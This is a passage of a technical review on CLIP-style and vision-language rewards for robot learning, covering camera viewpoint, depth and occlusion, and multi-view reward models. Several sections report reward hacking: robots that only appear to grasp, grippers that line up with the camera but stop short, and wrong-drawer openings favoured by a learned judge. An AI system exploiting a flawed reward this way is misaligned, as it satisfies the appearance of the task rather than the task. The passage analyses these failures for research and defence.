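A CLIP reward probably doesn't make much use of depth cues. *Can Language Understand Depth?* (2022) argues that CLIP's training is unlikely to teach it numerical distances. Its method therefore has CLIP choose between phrases such as "close" and "far", which is too coarse for the last few centimetres of a reach. *PureCLIP-Depth* (2026) describes earlier evidence that CLIP contains depth information that doesn't necessarily align with language. A reward that compares images with a goal sentence could therefore miss it.

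Robots often cope with this ambiguity when they act. *Tac2Pix* (2026) marks the readings of a robot hand's touch sensors on the camera image, where contacts on the front and back of an object can land in the same place. This overlap had little effect on performance, partly because the policy also received the finger positions and images from several cameras. A reward computed from one image lacks this extra information. Even if the policy receives the exact positions of the gripper and target, the reward doesn't train it to close a gap that leaves the reward unchanged.

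### The object disappears on contact

Grasping adds a second problem, because the fingers and wrist cover the object as they close around it. The object may be clearly visible during the approach, but at contact, when the reward has to distinguish a firm grasp from a near miss, the two can look almost identical. *RMTL* notes that a camera with a clear view of the cube can lose it behind the gripper a moment later. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) likewise reports that single-view reward models fail where fine progress is visible only from a camera near the wrist.

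*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes that robots learn to move their wrist cameras when objects are hidden, because a new angle can remove an occlusion "that no processing could see through".

People have trouble with such views too. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and a robot learned from their choices. In a grasping task, the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to the judges' single perspective. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. Since the judges already knew what a grasp looks like, the fix suggests that the picture had lacked a usable depth cue.

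Another solution is to wait until the arm is out of the way. *QT-Opt* (2018) trained a robot to pick objects out of a bin. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the camera's view and the system took a picture. The robot then tried to drop the object back into the bin, and the system took another picture. If the pictures differed enough, the attempt counted as a success. Of 28 failures this test recorded for a policy with a 96% success rate, 3 were really successes. The test also gives only one reward per attempt.

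Making the arm invisible in the reward images, as Wang and colleagues did, also prevents the fake grasp, because an invisible hand can't appear to hold anything. This doesn't work for a reaching task, where the reward has to depend on the gripper's position. For reaching, it is better to choose a camera that views the important direction from the side, as Mahmoudieh and colleagues did for their spatial relations.

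### What training does with a blind spot

A test on recorded successes can easily miss the depth problem. In those recordings the gripper reaches the target, so the distance between them shrinks both in the image and in reality. A reward that measures only the distance in the image will therefore look accurate.

Moving the gripper sideways until it lines up with the target in the image raises the score, but moving it along the camera's line of sight barely changes it. Training can therefore produce a robot that lines its gripper up with the target and stops 20 cm short.

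Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, give a formula for how training amplifies such errors. It applies to training that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under that penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here τ is one attempt at the task, π₀(τ) is its probability before training, r(τ) is its reward, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With a strong penalty, a type of failure becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores lower than success.

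Here is the formula applied to the reaching task, with invented rewards and starting rates and β = 0.1:

| Outcome | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper visibly away from the target | 0.2 | 80% | 7% |
| Gripper lined up, but at the wrong depth | 0.6 | 15% | 70% |
| Gripper at the target | 0.6 | 5% | 23% |

Most of the trained robot's attempts are failures that look right to the camera, yet this reward would pass two common checks. The success rate more than quadruples with training. Before training, in a random pair of one success and one failure, the reward scores the success higher 92% of the time, counting ties as half. A weaker penalty wouldn't help, because successes and failures that look right get the same score, so there would still be three of these failures for every success.

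Luo and colleagues found this pattern in a real experiment, although their robot's mistake was to act on the wrong object. The task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet, and the reward came from Robometer, a model trained to judge videos of robots. These are the changes after training, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
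|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Before training, Robometer ranked successes above failures in 85% of pairs. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure stayed high because most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. The error also affected a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training on true completion.

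Both drawers were visible to the camera, so this isn't evidence about depth. But the formula applies to any failure that scores well. Wrong-object failures also grew in the other runs that used LIV, an image-text model whose similarity score works like a CLIP reward.

Luo and colleagues use the formula for a check before training. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes and compare the average reward of the suspicious failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. The check gave the right prediction in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

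For a reaching task, a simulator could label every attempt that ended on the camera's line of sight to the target but away from the target itself. This check would miss failures that the initial policy never produces, because the formula only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, while training can also create new behaviour.

False rewards may also do more damage than missed ones. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games with similarity rewards from CLIP and a related video model. The rewards often favoured behaviour that didn't follow the instruction, and wrongly rewarding failures hurt learning more than failing to reward successes. If the same holds for robots, rewarding a gripper that only looks right does more harm than missing a real grasp that the camera can't see. The *QT-Opt* policy learned well despite some missed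 successes, which is consistent with this.

In the worst case, the predicted reward rises but the robot never completes the task. This happened over five training runs in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-VL, a model that answers in text, to judge whether a simulated robot had completed a nut-assembly task. The model often labelled the task complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

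### A gripper that lined up with the camera

The most direct test of the depth problem is a 2025 report by three students in a Stanford course. They used FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves its gripper to a red sphere. For the rewards in this part of the project, they used Gemma-3 instead of CLIP. Gemma-3 is a generative vision-language model that takes an image and generates a number.

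Before training, the students placed the gripper in different positions and measured how well Gemma's rewards correlated with its true closeness to the sphere. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and sphere were side by side in the camera's view, −0.2 when one was behind the other, and 0.1 for random positions. Testing random positions would therefore have been enough to show that the reward was poor.

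They then trained a policy on these rewards and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's forward axis, running through the target. The gripper came within 5 cm of the target in only 7% of attempts. (Elsewhere the report puts the success rate at 0%.)

To fix this, the students trained again with half of the parallel simulations filmed from the front and half from the side. They call this randomizing the camera, although there were only two fixed views. The clustering along the camera's axis largely disappeared. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 12 cm of the target.

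The geometry predicts this, provided the policy has no information about which camera is scoring it. A gripper that stops 20 cm short along the front camera's axis looks right in half of the simulations and clearly wrong in the other half, so the target itself has the best average score. With that information, the policy could learn a separate trick for each camera.

The students' prompt asked Gemma for the negative distance *in pixels* between the gripper and the sphere. It added that if the sphere wasn't visible, it must be behind the gripper, so the gripper was probably close. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would give a high reward whenever the gripper lined up with the sphere in the image, even if the two were far apart in depth. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a robot does when its reward measures distance in a picture, but much weaker evidence that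 Gemma couldn't have judged depth if asked to.

The students tested one robot task and could do only a few runs because training took about 35 hours. The change from 7% to 41% is large, but its exact size could depend on a lucky or unlucky run.

### Comparable tests with CLIP

The students expected CLIP to have the same weakness but didn't test it on the robot arm. Their other results suggest that it might fail differently. In Minigrid, where an agent crosses a small grid seen from above, CLIP gave its highest score to the goal square but nearly the same score to all the others, and the agent wandered. A robot can learn the camera trick only if its reward rises as the gripper lines up with the target, and a CLIP reward may be too flat for that.

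In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms on ten MetaWorld tasks, mostly with LIV. Similarity rewards alone led to 0% success on all ten. One was a simple reaching task, which the robot learned in 60% of runs when it instead received a true reward only on success. That task is the closest match to FetchReach, but Fu and colleagues don't report where the gripper ended up. The gripper may have lined up with the target in the camera's view without reaching it, or the robot may have learned nothing useful.

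The paper shows the gripper's path in two other tasks. In the window-closing task, the gripper moved near the window without touching the handle. In the door-opening task, it went to where it would have been after opening the door, again without touching the handle. The paper is inconsistent about whether these policies also received the true reward for success. This hardly matters for the door, because the robot never succeeded during training and so never received that reward.

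In the door result, the gripper is where it would be if the task were finished, but the door is still shut. This looks a lot like a policy that satisfies only the camera. Missing depth could explain it but isn't needed to, because the closed door was presumably visible and the score may have responded more to the gripper than to the door. Comparing the final positions with the camera's axis would help separate the two explanations.

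*RMTL* comes closest to testing several cameras with a CLIP-style reward. Its robot had to pick up a cube, and the six cameras included a front and a side view at right angles to each other. When one sentence described the whole task, training failed with one camera and with all six. When each of three stages had its own sentence, the final system, using all six cameras, grasped the cube in about 98% of attempts. The extra cameras weren't enough by themselves, but the study can't show whether they were necessary, because it has no results for the three sentences with one camera.

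*RMTL* had another source of depth information. In the first phase of training, a rule chose the current sentence from the true distance between the gripper and the cube. If the gripper only lined up with the cube in the image, the rule would have kept the sentence for the approach. The robot also got a bonus for actually lifting the cube. These signals could have prevented a policy from satisfying only the camera, even if the averaged score didn't.

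Averaging also has a limit, because if five of six cameras can't see the fingers close, the one clear view supplies only a sixth of the reward. Reward models that process several views together, such as the one in *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), could in principle give the clear view more weight.

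## Methods that reduce dependence on a hand-chosen view

A camera view can make a reward unreliable because the object covers too few pixels, the score changes with the angle, or the image lacks necessary information. Methods exist for each problem, but none fixes all three, and all of them leave some choices to a person. Several also learn from robot data, so their rewards are no longer zero-shot.

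### Crops from a detector

Software can replace a hand-drawn crop by locating the object in every frame with an object detector or a segmenter, which marks the object's pixels. It then crops the full-resolution frame to the object plus a margin, enlarges the crop and passes it to CLIP. The reward stays zero-shot if the detector is ready-made.

The gain in pixels is easy to calculate, as with the 2 cm peg, but the effect on task success is unknown because none of the robot studies discussed so far trained a policy this way.

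Cropping around an object requires finding the right one first. In a cabinet with three drawers, the word "drawer" fits all of them, and "middle drawer" depends on a spatial relation, which image-text models handle badly. A crop around the wrong drawer is worse than no crop because it removes the right one from the picture. The robot could then collect the full reward for opening the wrong drawer. CLIP's heatmaps, which Mahmoudieh and colleagues used to find blocks, give a position for the crop but no reliable size.

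Small errors in the box matter too. Suppose the object fills 40% of the crop, and the box then grows by 10% in width and height although nothing has moved. The object's share drops to 33%. In the mixing model, if the object matches the sentence better than its surroundings by 0.05, the score falls by about 0.0035. Completing the task would add 0.024 at the original size (40% of the 0.06 assumed earlier), or about 0.0005 per step over 50 steps, so this one error cancels several steps of progress.

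A fixed-size crop avoids the fluctuation, but someone has to choose the size. Someone also has to choose the phrase, the detector's confidence threshold and what to do when the detector finds nothing.

### Averaging over cameras

Averaging a CLIP reward over several cameras keeps it zero-shot and requires no detector. It doesn't change the part of the score that depends only on the state. If the view-dependent parts, c(s, v) in the earlier formula, are equally large and uncorrelated across cameras, their average over six cameras is typically 1/√6, or about 41%, as large as the part from a single camera.

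Real cameras may not meet those conditions. Tu and colleagues tested Robometer, the pretrained model that scores robot videos, on 30 attempts at picking up a cube. With the best of five cameras, its scores correlated with true progress at 0.788. Averaging the scores from that camera and the worst one lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five gave 0.501.

Averaging the best camera's scores with pure noise of equal variance would give about 0.788/√2, or 0.56. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores gave only 0.434, so the worst camera's scores probably either varied more than the best camera's or moved in the wrong direction.

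Giving more weight to cameras with a clear view isn't a reliable fix. On a peg-insertion task, weighting by visibility gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

Averaging does better when one camera is known to be useful. Tu and colleagues also paired each test camera with the same fixed camera on four simulated tasks. In all 16 combinations of task and camera group, the average matched the order of moments in time better than the test camera alone. But they don't report how well the fixed camera did alone, so adding a second view to it may have helped little. A person also had to choose the fixed camera.

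### MVR: a different camera for each video

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, spread the cameras over training instead of using all of them at every moment. Their main tests involve a simulated humanoid that stands, runs, walks over slopes or sits on a chair. The visual reward comes from a small network that reads the robot's physical state. That network learns from ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that compares short videos with sentences:

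1. For one attempt in nine, the software renders a video from one of four cameras, chosen at random. The cameras stand at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around the robot.
2. ViCLIP compares segments of 64 frames with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot sitting on a chair".
3. The small network learns a relevance value for each robot state, so that comparisons between sequences of states match ViCLIP's comparisons between videos.
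4. A second part of the loss gives sequences similar internal codes when their videos have similar embeddings.
5. The program keeps the ten sequences with the highest video scores as references. It then rewards states according to how their relevance compares with that of the references.
6. It multiplies this visual reward by a weight w and adds it to the task's hand-written reward.

In step 3, let ψ be a video's score and $\bar f$ the average relevance of its states. The loss pushes the network towards

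$$\sigma\big(\bar f(\mathbf{s})-\bar f(\mathbf{s}')\big)=\sigma\big(\psi(\mathbf{o})-\psi(\mathbf{o}')\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where **s** and **s′** are two sequences of states, and **o** and **o′** are their videos. The two sides are equal when the difference in relevance equals the difference in score. If the videos come from different cameras, that difference includes the cameras' offsets. But the program picks cameras at random, so the offsets have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour and largely cancel over many comparisons.

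The network therefore learns something close to the average score from the four cameras, but requires no more rendering than a single camera. As with averaging, a misleading camera still affects the result, because it supplies a quarter of the videos.

Luo and colleagues trained policies with each of the four cameras alone, with random cameras (the standard method), and with a variant that fed all four videos to ViCLIP together. The scores are returns out of 1,000, averaged over three training runs. The average single-camera column is the mean of the four single-camera results.

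| Task | No visual reward | Average single camera | Best single camera | Random cameras | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 577 | 922 | 931 | 919 | 879 |
| Running | 648 | 676 | 875 | 749 | 673 |
| Walking over slopes | 515 | 626 | 658 | 735 | 596 |
| Sitting on a movable chair | 512 | 591 | 724 | 757 | 511 |

Luo and colleagues report that going from one view to four raised the return by 98 points for running, 96 for slopes and 98 for sitting. Those gains match the difference from the 90-degree camera specifically. Compared with the best camera for each task, random cameras scored 77 points higher on slopes and 33 higher on sitting, but 126 lower on running.

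The two gains are smaller than the variation between training runs, so they could be due to chance. The loss on running is less likely to be, because the rear camera scored 875 with a standard deviation of only 6. MVR seems most useful when nobody knows in advance which camera is best. It beat the average single camera by 73 to 166 points on the three harder tasks.

The best camera changed with the task. For sitting, the two side cameras averaged 691, compared with 490 for the front and back cameras. Luo and colleagues explain that the distance between robot and chair is easier to see from the side. From the front or back, that distance lies along the camera's line of sight, so it is harder to judge.

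Showing ViCLIP all four videos together quadrupled the computation and did worse than using random cameras on every task. For sitting, it did no better than using no visual reward. Luo and colleagues suggest that joining the videos disrupted the motion's continuity, which seems plausible for a model trained on ordinary single-camera clips.

MVR was also tested on a task in which the humanoid walks through a forest of thin poles that often hide parts of its body. It scored 956, compared with 602 without a visual reward. The task has no single-camera result, so the extra views may not be the cause of this large gain.

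Adding a wrist camera didn't improve average success on ten robot-arm tasks in MetaWorld, which went from 54% to 51%. Success rose from 60% to 80% on both pushing an object past a wall and unplugging a peg, but fell from 50% to 20% on pushing a block backwards. With five runs per task, each of these per-task changes amounts to only one or two runs' worth of success.

MVR still requires a lot of human input. Someone has to place four cameras, write the text prompt and supply a task reward. Without the task reward, returns stayed below 10 on all four humanoid tasks. On MetaWorld, MVR with a simple success signal in place of the detailed task reward achieved average success comparable to that of a robot trained on the detailed reward alone.

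Luo and colleagues also chose w separately for each task from three values. They describe the visual reward as fading to zero once the robot matches the references:

$$r_{\text{VLM}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(s)-f(s')\big)\big]$$

Under this formula, a state exactly as relevant as the references gets log σ(0), or about −0.69, and the reward still increases if relevance rises further. In successful sitting attempts, the average size of the visual reward fell to about 23% of its early value. The visual reward therefore weakens but doesn't disappear, and the choice of w still matters.

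### AnyviewMeter: two views in one model

Tu and colleagues trained their model, AnyviewMeter, to combine views, which ViCLIP was not trained to do. AnyviewMeter starts from Robometer and learns to estimate progress on one task, on a scale from 0 to 1, using one or two cameras.

The model receives each camera's geometry along with its images. For every small region of an image, the software calculates the ray from the camera through that region into the scene. If **c** is the camera's position and **d** is the ray's direction, the model receives the three components of **d** and the three components of the moment **m** = **c** × **d**. The moment is needed because many parallel lines share the same direction, and it identifies which of them the ray lies on.

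These numbers let the model relate regions in different pictures. For two rays i and j, the quantity

$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_j+\mathbf{m}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

is zero if the rays cross or are parallel. Any other value rules out that the two regions show the same point. A zero doesn't prove that they do, because something may block one camera's view before the crossing point.

The program also interleaves the frames by time, with camera A's frame before camera B's at each moment. Robometer normally lets each frame use only earlier items in the sequence, so B's frame could use A's from the same moment, but not the reverse. Tu and colleagues changed the attention rules so that the two frames can use each other but still can't use frames from later moments.

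They compared this with a version of Robometer trained on the same data but which scored each camera separately and averaged the scores. The table shows their results averaged over four groups of camera positions and includes Kendall's tau for the order of moments in time.

| Task | Progress error, averaged views | Progress error, joint views | Tau, averaged views | Tau, joint views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
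| Picking up a cube | 0.106 | 0.035 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.146 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

According to the paper, the error fell by 41% to 69% in the individual camera groups, but tau improved much less. The error includes any constant offset, which does not affect tau, so some of the drop in error may come from a better-calibrated scale. That would help someone who sets a success threshold more than it would help training.

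Most of the improvement also came from joint processing rather than camera geometry. For picking up a cube, a joint model had an average error of 0.039 without camera rays and 0.035 with them. The rays help more with a single camera, where they cut the error by 14% to 27%.

On a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the error across three tasks fell from 0.103 with averaged views to 0.081 with joint views, and tau rose from 0.87 to 0.89. The recordings contained only successful demonstrations, some of which Tu and colleagues reversed, froze or partly rewound to create other patterns of progress. The simulated data included failed attempts, but these had no progress labels and didn't count towards the reported errors. Such a test can easily miss cases where a gripper only appears to reach its target.

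Tu and colleagues haven't trained a policy with AnyviewMeter, so its effect on a robot's success is unknown. The method is also not zero-shot, because each task needs hundreds of simulated attempts with progress labels (or 50 to 200 demonstrations on the real robot), calibrated cameras and a separate round of training.

### DiTaR: learning which changes matter

A second camera isn't always available. Li and colleagues, who ran the zoom test on ReWiND, built a reward model called DiTaR that tries to ignore the camera while watching through only one. It has the same aim as the scene encoder in *MARVL*, but it uses written instructions instead of matched pictures from several angles:

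1. A frozen video network compresses each five-frame clip into codes for its beginning and its end.
2. An encoder and a decoder learn to reconstruct the end of the clip from its beginning, the instruction and a small extra code. The instruction already identifies the task, so the extra code should mostly carry other things, such as appearance and background.
3. Li and colleagues freeze both networks and take the instruction away from the decoder. A second encoder learns to supply what is now missing, which should be the change that matters for the task.
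4. Another network learns to predict this second code from the preceding frames and the instruction.
5. The prediction error $e_t$ gives a score $\phi_t=e^{-e_t}$, and the reward is the change in that score over four time steps.

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, the score rises from 0.607 to 0.741 and the reward is the difference, 0.134. A constant shift in the score would cancel out.

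The separation in steps 2 and 3 isn't guaranteed. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify how far the drawer is open in a given clip, so that information could end up in the first code along with the background. The policy results suggest that the second code is still useful. On 12 MetaWorld tasks, the full method reached 94.3% success, compared with 67.2% when an ordinary reconstruction code replaced the second code.

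To test sensitivity to the camera, Li and colleagues changed the view of a recorded attempt and measured how much the average reward moved:

| Change of view | DiTaR | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera, ManiSkill | 3.2% | 18.5% |
| Shifted camera, MetaWorld | 24.3% | 59.5% |
| Camera turned by 8 degrees, MetaWorld | 28.3% | 55.0% |
| Shifted camera, real robot | 4.2% | 60.8% |
| Camera turned by 8 degrees, real robot | 4.3% | 30.0% |

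DiTaR's reward changed less in every comparison, but the 3.2% figure comes from one pair of cameras in one simulator. In MetaWorld, shifting the camera still changed its reward by about a quarter.

Percentage changes are also an awkward way to compare different rewards, because they depend on where each scale has its zero. A rise in the average from 0.20 to 0.25 is a 25% increase, but if every reward were 1 higher, the same rise would be only about 4%.

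It is more informative to compare DiTaR's response to a camera shift with its response to a scrambled task. Li and colleagues shuffled neighbouring frames in MetaWorld videos, which scrambles the course of the task without changing the view. The shuffle lowered DiTaR's average reward by 22.2%, while moving the camera changed it by 24.3%. On real videos, the shuffle lowered it by 3.2% and the camera shift changed it by 4.2%. By this measure, DiTaR responds about as strongly to the camera as to a scrambled task. ReWiND did far worse because its reward hardly reacted to the shuffle.

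ReWiND reached 65.2% success on the MetaWorld tasks, compared with 56.8% for a robot without a learned reward. In a separate test on a real arm, Li and colleagues used the DiTaR and ReWiND rewards to relabel 150 recorded demonstrations and trained policies from them. The DiTaR policy succeeded in 83.3% of 30 trials and the ReWiND policy in 43.3%. These experiments didn't vary the camera between training runs, so the higher success rates may have little to do with robustness to viewpoint.

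DiTaR learns mostly from real robot videos with instructions, and 5% of its training data comes from MetaWorld and ManiSkill. One model then serves many tasks, which takes less work than training AnyviewMeter separately for each. But DiTaR isn't a zero-shot CLIP reward, and in the simulated experiments the robot also received a true reward for success and a bonus for exploring.

### RoboReward: more robots, scenes and cameras

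Another approach is to train on so many recordings that no single camera position dominates. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 45,072 scored examples from many robots, filmed by cameras on the robots and around them. Given a video of a whole attempt, each model outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success).

Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting successful videos short and by pairing complete videos with instructions the robot hadn't followed. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf". This trains the model to compare the video with the instruction, which is necessary for a reward if the robot might open the wrong drawer.

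Their benchmark contains 2,831 episodes with scores that people checked. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it, including their own. The average error, in points on the five-point scale, was:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 |
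| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The results were also uneven, which is more relevant here. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one collection of recordings to 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B's reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot.

Lee and colleagues describe these as swings across robots, scenes and viewpoints. But the collections differ in robot, scene, viewpoint and task all at once, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the camera.

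The practical test is more encouraging. Lee and colleagues improved a real robot arm's policy with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The success rates come from 20 trials each:

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
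| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was not trained further on these tasks or scenes, so it was zero-shot for the new tasks, although not for robots in general. Its training data included thousands of recordings of the same type of arm, filmed by external cameras, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with an unusual camera.

In a simulated experiment, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of policies trained with it. This is some reason to expect AnyviewMeter's lower error to help a robot. However, the experiment covered only three tasks and mostly compared training stages of one kind of model, so it provides little evidence about errors caused by the camera.

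### ROVER and the wrist camera

*ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that generative models' judgments also depend on the camera view. They might depend on it less than a single cosine similarity does, because generative models can describe a picture in words before judging it.

ROVER prompts a vision-language model to split a task into parts and estimate progress frame by frame. The model receives at most three frames at a time: the first frame of the current part, the previous frame and the new one. Schroeder and colleagues tested it on 543 videos of 27 tasks in simulated kitchens, including many failed attempts, and compared its estimates with progress calculated from object positions. The main results use Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024.

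ROVER and the methods it was compared with all did better with a camera on the robot's wrist than with a fixed camera to the left or right. Schroeder and colleagues think the arm or other objects sometimes hid the gripper or its target from the fixed cameras, so they used the wrist view for their main results.

Hidden objects may explain only part of the gap. The outside cameras were far enough away to show the whole arm, so the objects must also have been smaller in the picture. The experiment changed distance, angle and occlusion together, and a closer outside camera could have narrowed the gap.

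ROVER beat the methods it was compared with from every camera, so splitting up the task helped regardless of the view, although the view still affected the results. ROVER's main benefit was to keep the model's progress estimates from rising steadily in long videos where the robot had gone wrong.

A wrist camera doesn't always help. It made little difference on average in MVR, and in Tu and colleagues' real-robot test, the fixed and wrist cameras did almost equally well alone, with tau values of 0.849 and 0.844. The moving background could make a wrist camera a poor choice for a plain CLIP reward. A model that can describe the scene may separate the target from the background more easily.

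### Which problem each method repairs

| Method | Too few pixels | Unstable response to angle | Missing information | Main human input | Zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic crop | Yes, if the original image has the detail | No | No | Object phrase, margin, confidence threshold | Yes, with a ready-made detector |
| Averaged cameras | No | Partly | Partly, but poor views dilute good ones | Camera positions | Yes |
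| MVR | No | Partly | Partly, over many videos | Four cameras, task reward, weight | Only the video model; the reward network learns during the task |
| AnyviewMeter | No | Yes, in tests on recordings | Yes, if another camera shows it | Calibration, recordings and labels for each task | No |
| DiTaR | No | Partly | No | Robot videos with instructions, true reward for success | No |
| RoboReward | No | Not tested separately | No | Large set of scored robot recordings | For new tasks, but trained on robots |
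| ROVER | No | No | No | Camera position, prompts with example subtasks | Yes |

Only the automatic crop makes a small object larger in the image. AnyviewMeter receives images of 256 × 256 pixels and divides each into an 8 × 8 grid. In a view 64 cm wide, a 2 cm peg would be 8 pixels across, a quarter of the width of one grid square. The model still estimated progress on peg insertion with a small error, but it could have relied on the position of the arm, which tracks progress closely in successful attempts. A robot in training could drop the peg and still move its arm correctly, in which case the arm's position would no longer track progress.

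Cropping and a second camera might work well together. If the cameras are calibrated, software that finds the peg in one image can calculate the line on which it must appear in the other, and use that line to reject many false detections. Both crops could then show the peg at a useful size, and one could show depth that is hard to judge from the other. The robot studies discussed so far haven't tested this combination, and a plain CLIP reward would still need a way to merge the two scores.

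## How much of the success belongs to the person who chose the view

In every experiment described so far, someone placed the camera, and often also chose the crop, the colours and what to hide. Yet the main attraction of a zero-shot CLIP reward is that the user only has to write a sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues say they provided a single sentence for each humanoid task, but they also moved the camera and recoloured the robot. Mahmoudieh and colleagues describe a method that uses only goal text and images, but they picked the camera according to the spatial relation in the text. *Reward-Zero*, according to its summary, provides rewards without task-specific engineering, but Zhang and colleagues replaced commands with descriptions of the finished state after finding that commands inflated the scores of the captioning models they also tested.

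The criticism is that a person who knew the task helped shape these rewards by arranging the image. If so, some of the credit for the trained robot belongs to that person, and a user with less knowledge or less time to experiment may get a worse result from the same text prompt.

### The view is part of the reward

Let d stand for the observation design, which covers the camera, crop, textures and anything hidden from view. With the same notation as before, the reward for state s is

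$$R_d(s)=\cos\big(\mathbf{u},\,f(\psi_d(s))\big)$$

The sentence embedding **u** and CLIP's image network f stay the same, but each design gives a different reward function. Now suppose that someone tries a set of designs D, trains a robot with each and keeps the one that succeeds most often:

$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\in D}\;F\big(\mathcal{A}(R_d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, which turns a reward into a policy, and F measures the policy's true success. Nobody has trained CLIP on the task, but the final reward still depends on F, because the designer used F to choose among the designs.

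*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) carries out this kind of search openly. A language model writes programs that define both what a policy observes and how it is rewarded, and the search favours the programs whose policies succeed. The observations are numbers from the simulator that go to the policy, so this isn't a test of reward cameras, but it does show how much the choice of observations can matter. In a grid world where the agent has to place one object next to another, searching over rewards alone led to 19% success, while searching over both rewards and observations led to 99%.

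*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated ways of writing reward functions, calls a method supervised if it uses the benchmark's score during the search and unsupervised if it doesn't. By that standard, a CLIP reward is supervised if someone chose its camera by comparing success rates. Pointing the camera at the drawer because the drawer has to be in the picture uses knowledge of the task but no measurements of success. Some cases fall in between. For example, Cui and colleagues used labels of true success to choose the best ways to calculate similarity. Even then, sentence goals did slightly worse than chance.

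Choosing one of ten designs by testing them passes at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information from the success measurements to the reward. A hand-written reward function contains far more. But a single bit can determine whether the score rises or falls as the drawer opens, so a few bits may turn a useless reward into a good one.

Language-model researchers have had a similar argument about prompts. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that models praised for learning from a few examples often relied on prompts chosen using many more examples, which they call tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, researchers choose the prompt using only the few examples. When Perez and colleagues did this with five examples, the chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the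 gap between an average prompt and the best.

By the same standard, a reward would be truly zero-shot only if someone fixed the camera view before measuring any success on the task. CLIP itself doesn't quite meet this standard. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* acknowledges that CLIP's developers repeatedly checked results on full validation sets, which it calls "unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios".

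### How a meaningless score can pass a test

Trying many views also gives luck more chances. Suppose someone tests each view on four frames from a successful attempt and keeps a view if its scores put the frames in the right order. Four frames have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a score that has nothing to do with the task passes with probability 1/24, or about 4%. If the person tries ten views with independent scores, the probability that at least one passes is

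$$1-\left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^{10}\approx 0.35$$

Real views are correlated because nearby cameras capture almost the same image. If the ten views behave like three independent ones, the probability that at least one passes falls to 12%. Trying three crops and two wordings for each of the ten views raises it again, because that makes 60 combinations. If those were independent, at least one would pass 92% of the time.

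The frames are also correlated, which makes the test easier to pass. As an arm moves steadily across the picture, a meaningless score may steadily rise or fall with it. If all such scores either rise throughout or fall throughout, with equal probability, half of all views would pass, rather than the 1/24 expected when scores vary randomly from frame to frame.

If the same view also has to order a second successful attempt correctly, the chance that a view passes by luck drops from 35% to 1.7%. The second attempt may not expose a score that follows the arm, since the arm probably moves the same way in both. Detecting that requires a failed attempt with similar arm movements.

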